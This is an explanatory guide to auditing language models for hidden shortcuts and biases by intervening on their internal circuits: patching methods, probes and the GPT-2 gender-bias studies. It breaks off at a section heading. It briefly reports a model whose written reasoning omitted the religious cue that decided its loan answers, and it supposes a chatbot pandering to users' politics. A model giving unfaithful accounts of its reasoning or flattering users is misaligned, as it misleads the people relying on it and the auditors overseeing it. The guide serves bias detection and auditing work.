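# Auditing AI models for hidden shortcuts and biased heuristics by intervening on their circuits

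## What a circuit audit looks for and the parts of a model it examines

A circuit audit is an attempt to find the rule behind a neural network's answers. The auditor changes or removes internal parts of the network, runs it again and measures how the output changes. The techniques come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks. Auditors use these techniques when they suspect that a model gives right answers for the wrong reason, as when a hiring model reacts to first names.

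Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, show why it can be hard to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies from the dataset in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in occupation classification. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label all the biographies correctly by learning either profession or gender. Testing it on new biographies of male professors and female nurses would not show which rule it had learned, because both rules give the same answer. The rules disagree only on female professors and male nurses, and there the classifier mostly followed gender.

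### Shortcuts, heuristics and stereotypes

Gender is a shortcut in this case, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue. It gives a toy example in which a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. This network learned position, and it fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Test scores cannot show which of the three rules a network uses if the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures.

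The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Collecting more data does not reliably fix this, since many shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as the grass in most photographs of cows.

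A heuristic is a rule of thumb inside the model that works on some inputs and fails on others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for heuristics in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One candidate was to answer "yes" if the two sentences share their words. This often works, but it fails on a pair such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, did very poorly on a test set full of examples where such rules fail. Heuristics are part of the model, unlike shortcuts, which are in the data. Some heuristics exploit a shortcut, while others are crude versions of the correct procedure, such as a rough method for adding numbers.

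*A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines stereotypes as generalised associations that ascribe fixed characteristics to people because of the group they belong to. For an audit, a stereotype is a learned association between a social group and a trait or role that affects the model's output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the language model GPT-2, which assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he" after the words "The nurse said that". This prompt has no correct answer, so the stereotype is not a shortcut here, but it becomes one when the model has to classify people and the training data contain the same imbalance. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that gaps between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their occupation correlated with the existing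 gender imbalance in those occupations.

### What tests from the outside leave open

Auditors can find many shortcuts without looking inside the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access adds everything inside the model, including the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The standard black-box test uses a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the suspected cue. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on pairs of loan applications that differed in what they said about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Since nothing else was meant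 to differ within a pair, this is good evidence that the cue changes decisions. A model's written reasoning may leave out the cue that decided the answer. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other, and justified both decisions by the same debt figures without mentioning religion.

Someone usually has to think of a cue before testing it. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step. They showed a language model 30 inputs from each task, had it propose attributes that might sway a decision, and generated test pairs for each attribute. They tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions, and found the gender and race effects that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing that those researchers had not covered. But a cue still goes untested if it looks irrelevant to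 the person or model listing cues, and networks do pick up such cues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

Black-box tests also don't show how a model computes its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut. Knowing which method a model uses helps auditors predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs and repair it. With black-box testing alone, the main way to repair a model is to train it further on the examples it got wrong, which Casper and colleagues warn can leave the underlying fault in place. They add that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule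 out failures without further assumptions.

Still, outside tests are fast and need few resources, so they should usually come first. An auditor who has biographies of male nurses and female professors can expose the gender rule without examining the model's internals. Internal examination is most justified when such examples are missing. Marks and colleagues point to tasks in which each class of input comes from a different source, so the source always reveals the class.

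### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each token position through the model's layers.

Each layer adds to the total in two steps. Its attention heads move information between positions. In "The nurse said that", a head can bring information about "nurse" forward to the position of "that", where the model has to predict the next word. The layer's MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately, by means of many simple units called neurons. If one leaves aside a rescaling step, the result at any position is a plain sum:

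*final residual stream = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers*

The model uses the total at the last position to compute its logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts them into probabilities. Auditors often measure a model's preference by the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of two possible answers. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the nurse prompt, the difference is about 2.0 in favour of "she", based on the figures of Vig and colleagues. After "The man said that", where GPT-2 gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, the difference is about 2.6 in favour of "he".

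These models are convenient to audit because they add together the outputs of their parts. An auditor can remove or replace what one attention head adds and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

### Changing the parts

A *component* is any part of the network that an auditor can change separately. One attention head is a component, and so is the whole layer that contains it. An *activation* is the set of numbers that a component produces for a given input. For example, a single neuron might produce 0.2 at the word "nurse" and 3.5 at the word "man".

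Single neurons and heads are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore often look for a *direction*, a line in activation space along which a concept varies. If the activations for women's biographies lie towards one end of a line and those for men's towards the other, a new biography's position along that line is a measure of gender. Another option is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Both approaches assume that the model stores concepts along straight lines. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

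A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that is said to produce a particular behaviour. A well-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences such as A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the score of C as the next token.

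Audits rely mainly on two interventions. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or another uninformative value. An auditor might set one head's output to its average over many sentences and check whether GPT-2 still gives "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that". *Activation patching* runs the model on one input while inserting an activation recorded on another. For example, an auditor could record a neuron's activation on "The man said that", insert it while the model processes the nurse sentence, and measure how far the probabilities shift towards "he". The two methods can give different results for the same component because ablation removes everything the component contributes on that input, including information unrelated to gender, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two sentences.

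Auditors need to intervene on a model's components because observing a component's activity doesn't show whether it affects the answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a component can be very active on the inputs an auditor cares about and still make no difference to the answer, for instance because a later layer cancels its contribution.

### Three claims an audit can make

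An auditor may claim that the information is present in the model, that the model uses it, or that the model uses it through a particular circuit. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

To show that information is present, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property such as gender from the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that the last step of BERT's computation hardly depended on some information that a probe could read. The probe was 85% accurate at telling from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then removed from the activations every direction that let a probe of this kind do appreciably better than that baseline. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%.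 When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by less than a point.

A negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no probe can detect a user's politics in the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless conversations. The strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was, since a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

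Showing that the model uses the information requires changing that information and seeing the output change. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), word prediction accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. Comparing outputs on a counterfactual pair of inputs can also show that the model uses the information, without access to its internals, but doesn't show where in the model this happens. An internal test covers only the part of the model it changes, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage than the one they tested.

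Correlations between cues weaken both kinds of test. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies in their dataset and found that other words still acted as proxies for gender. An auditor who says that a model uses gender therefore has to specify exactly what they changed.

The claim about a circuit is the strongest. It names the components and connections through which the cue reaches the answer. To support it, the auditor has to show that the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated and remains when everything else is ablated. Barez and colleagues report that a small circuit rarely passes both tests, since models often have several redundant pathways to the same output. If patching one attention head changes many hiring decisions, the auditor can therefore conclude that the model uses the information the head carries. The auditor can't conclude that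 the model would be fair without the head, because the same cue may reach the output by another path.

### The stages of an audit

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of any device, from an engine to a neural network, into taking it apart, describing what the parts do and checking the description. An audit for shortcuts also needs a suspicion to start from and a report at the end:

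1. State the suspected shortcut and build inputs on which it and the intended rule give different answers.
2. Locate the components that carry the cue to the output.
3. Interpret them, by finding out what each one responds to and what it does to the answer.
4. Ablate the components that should not matter and test the model again.
5. Measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, and look for other circuits that would explain it equally well.
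6. Report the inputs, interventions and results in enough detail for a second auditor to repeat them.

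## Stating the suspected shortcut and building the test inputs

"The model may be biased" is too vague to test. An auditor first has to turn it into a statement that specifies a behaviour, a cue, a population of inputs and a measure. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model recommends IT applicants for interview more often if their names are common among white men than if their names are common among Black men. The behaviour is the recommendation and the cue is the name. The population might be real IT résumés, and the measure might be the gap between the two recommendation rates.

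Changing any of these parts can change the verdict. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same 120 résumés with the applicant's gender varied. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women and mostly rated them as better qualified, yet five of the seven offered women less pay. An audit of hiring or pay alone would have found bias in only one direction. The population matters too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found hiring bias that appeared only when the prompt included realistic details such as a description of the employer.

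### Building a counterfactual pair

Karvonen and Marks give an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and rejected "Todd Baker (He/him)" on the same résumé. Race and gender both changed, so an auditor can't tell from this pair which one made the difference. To isolate race, an auditor could compare Todd Baker with Tyrone Baker and keep "he/him" in both versions. The name has to change everywhere, including in the email address. To test gender, the pronouns in the text must change too, since a mismatched pronoun would be a second difference between the versions.

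The next check is how the model splits each name into tokens. For example, "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*). An extra token shifts all later text by one position, so an auditor can no longer copy an activation from one run into the same position in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore recommend swapping the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. They compared this with adding random noise to the key words' vectors, and the two methods identified different attention heads in GPT-2. With noise, a head that helps with the task seemed to hinder it, perhaps because noise produces inputs unlike those the model normally processes.

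Matching tokens narrows the choice of names more for some groups than for others. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 7,469 fairly common first names against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Of the names associated with white men, 64.8% were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. An auditor who uses only single-token names will therefore have few Black women's names to choose from, and those may be unusual. Pairing two-token names with other two-token names reduces this problem.

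An and Rudinger (2023) found in *Nichelle and Nancy* that models treated names from different racial groups differently even when the names had the same number of tokens. Token count also affected how models treated names from the same group, so it is worth controlling for.

### What else the cue signals

Names carry information about age, class and familiarity as well as race and gender. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models favoured older and more popular names as well as white ones, and the results depended heavily on the sentence.

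Class is especially hard to separate from race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research showing that, within a racial group, people perceive race less strongly from names common among highly educated mothers. Choosing the names that signal race most clearly may therefore make the class confound worse. Class alone can also strongly affect a model's choices. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), ten models choosing between candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. If a model associates a Black-sounding name with a working-class background, a preference about class could look like a preference about race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that name-based tests can't fully separate race and class, and describes any gap as a response to everything the name conveys.

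Other cues have confounds too. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. They acknowledge that a college can still signal prestige or academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, whereas Emory is coeducational.

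One response is to test several cues for the same group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled users' race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and measured how each cue shifted three models' advice. The shifts for Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the cue type was the same, while the shifts for the same group under different cue types had a correlation of only 0.66. For some tasks, a model appeared to favour Black users under one cue and white users under another. An auditor who has tested only names should therefore report an effect of names, and report an effect of race only if the result holds across cues.

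### Choosing the measure

For a yes-or-no decision, the logit difference is

*LD = logit("Yes") − logit("No")*

and the effect of the cue on one pair is

*Δ = LD(version A) − LD(version B)*

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used this measure on two small Gemma 2 models. They inserted "African-American" or "white" into the same hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. For uterine fibroids, Δ averaged 0.51, with "Yes" scoring higher when the patient was Black. A shift of 0.51 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 1.7. This would raise the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 62%, but from 99% to only 99.4%.

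As this example shows, the logit difference picks up small effects that leave the decision unchanged, which helps an auditor find components that each contribute a little. But a clear gap in logits may not change the decision for any applicant or patient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's score falls. An intervention that simply damages the model can have this effect, so they advise checking each answer's score separately.

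Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and hiring decisions often don't have one. Even when there is one, accuracy can hide the effect of a cue. If changing the name in 100 cases makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers changed. Accuracy also doesn't register any component whose contribution is too small to change an answer by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better suited to checking a finished circuit than to searching for one.

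The rate of changed decisions would include all ten changes in this example, but it would not show that they cancelled out. It also includes changes unrelated to the cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs on an identical prompt. The figure was 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. If 8% of such decisions change when the patient's name does, that is no evidence of bias. The auditor needs to compare the rate with how often the model's decisions change on an identical prompt, and report how many decisions moved in each direction.

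In patching experiments, researchers often convert the logit difference into a fraction, as Zhang and Nanda do:

*fraction restored = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD original − LD altered)*

A value of 1 means that inserting one activation from the original prompt into the run on the altered prompt restores the whole difference between their results. The fraction becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same result, because the denominator is then close to zero. Many prompt pairs in bias audits have this problem.

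### When using the attribute is wrong

A circuit can show that a model uses race, but not whether it should. One of the two standards Ahsan and Wallace contrast is demographic parity, which requires the model to say "yes" equally often for each group. Suppose a disease affects 30 in 100 patients in one group and 10 in 100 in another. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would fail this standard. To pass, it would have to miss cases in the first group or give false alarms in the second.

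They adopt the narrower standard that race should not influence the answer where it is irrelevant to the task. Counterfactual pairs test this directly. But a model can meet this standard and still reject most applicants from one group because of some other factor more common in that group, so an auditor who cares about such outcomes has to measure them separately.

Whether race is relevant depends on the task. Uterine fibroids and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that develops in pregnancy) are more common among Black patients, so a model that invents typical cases could reasonably make a larger share of the patients Black. But Ahsan and Wallace regard the shares they measured, 99% for fibroids and 85% for hypertension, as exaggerated. When the task is to find evidence in one patient's notes, they argue that the model should use that patient's history rather than population rates.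 By that standard, the gap of 0.51 is a bias, though a doctor who thinks any risk estimate should include population rates might accept part of it.

Auditors can reduce such disputes by choosing tasks carefully. Tonneau and colleagues asked for salary advice in prompts that already gave the job, location, education and experience, so that race and gender had no legitimate role in the answer. Where a dispute remains, the auditor should write down the standard before seeing the results.

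### Measuring the bias before looking inside

Before searching for a circuit, an auditor should confirm that the bias exists in the model's behaviour and estimate its size, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Otherwise, the auditor may be explaining noise.

Comparing groups whose inputs differ in other ways can make a model look biased when it isn't. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In one check, Black applicants seemed to be at a disadvantage of 0.32, but the gap shrank to 0.01 once the researchers accounted for differences between the two groups' applications. The test format can also hide a bias. When applications were identical except for the names, or except for a hobby, the models ranked them as tied every time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the applications varied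 in quality and each group had equally strong ones.

The spread of scores across groups has to be compared with the spread that noise alone produces across the same number of scores. Morla and colleagues at first compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and took it for a substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random values is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so almost all of the apparent bias came from the number of groups.

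An audit that finds no bias should also estimate how small a bias it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran found no demographic difference that remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. To check their method, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Young and Matthews detected no racial difference in opioid decisions, but the first of their two studies couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They recommend using several names per group, so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for a group effect.

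For yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs, Karvonen and Marks used McNemar's test, which takes only the pairs where the decision changed and tests whether the changes favour one side more than chance would explain. Ahsan and Wallace used a paired t-test on logit differences. If the gap is real, its size also gives the auditor a figure that the circuit should account for.

### How the examples shape the circuit

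Patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them reveals the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that make the answer a country, since both prompts require one. Similarly, a pair of résumés that differ only in a name can reveal how the name affects the decision, but not how the model assesses experience. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow variations to find components and a wider range of prompts to test a proposed circuit.

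A wider range brings its own difficulty, because the model may not process all the examples in the same way. Standard methods score how much each connection contributes on each example, average the scores over the dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections. The result is always one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks. One was addition. The other was recalling which object was in which box. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

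| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task hardly worked on the other task, but the mixed dataset produced a circuit that did well on both. This circuit shared 55% of its connections only with the box circuit and 15% only with the addition circuit. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

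The same problem can arise within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

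The researchers propose to fix this by grouping the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they recorded which connections mattered most, then clustered examples with similar patterns and found a circuit for each cluster. This separated different tasks completely and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. In these tests within a task, the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which an auditor would not know. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

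In a hiring audit, a single circuit found from a mixed pile of résumés may combine a route that starts from names with another that starts from colleges. A shortcut that affects only a few applications may mostly disappear when results are averaged across the pile. An auditor can guard against both problems by finding circuits separately for each cue and type of job, then testing each circuit on the other groups.

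## Locating the components that carry a shortcut

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and larger models can have thousands. Only some of them are likely to pass on a given cue. To find them, an auditor runs the model on one input of a counterfactual pair, replaces one component's output with the output it produces on the other input, and measures how much the model's answer changes.

### Activation patching

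Take a hiring model and two applications, A and B, that differ only in the name. Activation patching needs three runs:

1. Run the model on A and record the logit difference between "Yes" and "No".
2. Run the model on B and record the logit difference and the activation of every component.
3. Run the model on A again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one recorded on B. The later layers recompute their outputs from the new value.

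The change between the first run and the third is the component's indirect effect. The auditor compares it with the total effect of changing the name:

*total effect = LD(B) − LD(A)*

*indirect effect of component c = LD(A, with c as on B) − LD(A)*

Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 on A and −1.0 on B, so the model accepts A and rejects B. The total effect is −3.0. Replacing one head's activation on A with its activation from B lowers the logit difference on A to 0.5. The head's indirect effect is therefore −1.5, half the total effect of the name, although the model would still accept A. Repeating the third run for every component ranks the components by indirect effect.

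Patching also works in the other direction, from A into B. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that break a behaviour from patches that restore it, because the two can identify different components. Suppose two heads pass on A's name and either one is enough for the model to accept. Overwriting one during the run on A changes nothing, since the other still carries the name, but inserting either one into the run on B produces an acceptance. If the model needs both heads, overwriting either one during the run on A prevents acceptance, and inserting just one into the run on B isn't enough to produce it.

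Many patching experiments have a natural direction because one input is a corrupted version of the other. Zhang and Nanda, for example, insert activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. In a bias audit, neither applicant is a corrupted version of the other, so it makes sense to patch in both directions.

### Path patching

A head's indirect effect includes every consequence of changing it. The head may raise the score of "Yes" directly, or it may redirect a later head that does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to tell these routes apart. The researcher picks a sender, such as one head, and a receiver, such as a later head or the final logits. The model runs on the original input, but the receiver gets the sender's activation from the other input. Attention heads between the two keep their original values, so the change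 can't reach the receiver through them. The model then recomputes everything after the receiver.

Wang and colleagues used this to study how GPT-2 small completes prompts that first mention two people, Mary and John, and then end with "John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the other input, they used sentences with three unrelated names, which have no single correct answer. They began at the output and patched the path from each head to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive contributions. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.) These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. The researchers then made these heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that steer their attention away from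 the repeated name, "John". Working backwards this way, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

An auditor can follow a shortcut backwards from the decision to the cue in the same way. In this study, heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushed against the right answer, so patching them increased the logit difference. An auditor who keeps only the heads that favour a biased answer would overlook any that hold the bias back. The researchers also found backup heads that took over the copying only after the regular ones were ablated, so patching one head at a time can miss components like these.

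Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths, so that a researcher can test a complete hypothesis about a route. The researcher feeds the other input into every path that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The score is

*proportion explained = 1 − (average change from switching the "unimportant" paths) / (average change from switching all paths)*

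In a small two-layer model, the simple two-head account of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. The figure rose to 48.6% when the account also allowed the first-layer heads to pass on information about the token at their own position. A simple account of even a well-known circuit can therefore leave out much of what its components do.

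The result applies only to the inputs tested, and a good average may hide a few inputs on which the hypothesis fails badly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest investigating those inputs separately, since the model may use a different mechanism for them.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component and each pair of inputs. That is manageable for 144 heads, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate:

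*estimated effect of c = (activation of c on B − activation of c on A) · gradient*

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation moves slightly away from its value on A. If the activation is a list of numbers, the auditor multiplies the change in each number by that number's gradient and adds the results. A backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradients for all components at once. Analyzing the whole model therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs.

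For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 at "nurse" and 3.5 at "man", and the logit difference in favour of "she" falls by 0.3 for each unit the activation rises. The estimated effect of patching the neuron is 3.3 × (−0.3), or about −1.0. The estimate is exact only if the logit difference keeps falling at the same rate from 0.2 to 3.5.

Often it doesn't. Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the estimate misses important components:

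- **Saturated attention.** A head may attend so strongly to one word that a small nudge makes no difference. The gradient is then close to zero, even if the full change to the other input's value would send the head's attention elsewhere.
- **Cancellation.** A component may push the answer one way directly and the other way through later components. If the true effects are +1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1. An error of about 11% in the second number is enough to make the estimate zero.

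AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention pattern exactly before applying the gradient. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the patched component itself. They add a second term to the estimate:

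*corrected estimate = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ*

Here *δ* is the change in activation, *g* is the gradient, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. If the second term is large relative to the first, the original estimate is unreliable. In the neuron example, a second term of +0.8 would change the estimate from −1.0 to −0.2, and the ratio of 0.8 would be high enough to distrust the original estimate. Large changes in activation require applying the correction in several small steps. With five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with the original estimate, which takes less computation, and correcting only those with a high ratio.

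Another way to save computation is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct attribution patching's estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found in an example on GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction from prompt to prompt. Errors like these would not fully cancel out if an auditor averaged over many résumés. In tests on recalling facts, corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

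The estimate can also score connections instead of components, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested this method, called edge attribution patching, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet are"), it failed to find a faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because it scored the connection from the input to the first MLP layer too low. They got better circuits by averaging the gradient over five points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. *RelP* (2025) also takes little compute, but replaces the gradients with coefficients from another method of tracing a model's output back through its layers.

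One of the six tasks was gender bias, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Both versions of the estimate found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, but exact patching found better ones when the circuit had 500 connections or fewer. A gradient estimate is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist components for a bias audit, but it does not replace patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the components in order, starting with the largest estimate, to rule out false positives. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to check for any that the estimate missed, and use the results to put an upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

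### Tracing gender bias in GPT-2

These methods build on causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020. Statisticians use mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin may also affect their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated changing a word in the prompt as the drug, and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

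They measured bias as a ratio of probabilities. For "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, an increase of about 93 times its original value. Across 2,873 prompts built from 169 professions, the average increase in GPT-2 small was 112 times the original value. In a copy of the model with random weights it was 0.12 times, so the effect came from training.

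One study of attention heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical reading continues with "was caring" (the nurse) and the other with "was screaming" (the farmer). The researchers changed "she" to "he" and replaced the heads' attention patterns, one head at a time or in groups, with those from the changed sentence. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144. The first six heads selected by their search were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model.

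Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so ten strong heads could match a total that included both positive and negative contributions. Still, the result showed that researchers could narrow the search to a small part of the network.

The results were different for neurons. About 4% of them were enough to match the full effect in the profession prompts, and 57% of these were in the word embeddings (the initial token vectors) or the first layer. The location of "gender bias" in GPT-2 therefore depended on the task and on the type of component. The initial vector for "nurse" can already contain an association with "she", while working out whom a pronoun refers to requires attention to other words.

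Unlike the effects of individual heads, those of individual neurons also did not add up to their combined effect. The separate effects of all neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, but changing them together had an effect of 112.3. The researchers concluded that neurons reinforce one another. The measure may explain part of this difference, because ratios multiply. If each of 100 neurons raises a ratio by 4%, the separate effects sum to 4, but together they make the ratio about 50 times as large. Logit differences are logarithms of such ratios, so they add when the ratios multiply. This makes them better for dividing an effect among components.

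Replacing "nurse" with "man" will identify components that process the literal meaning of gendered words as well as those that carry the stereotype, because "man" is male by definition and "nurse" is only stereotypically female. Comparing two professions would target the stereotype more closely.

### How localised and stable biased connections are

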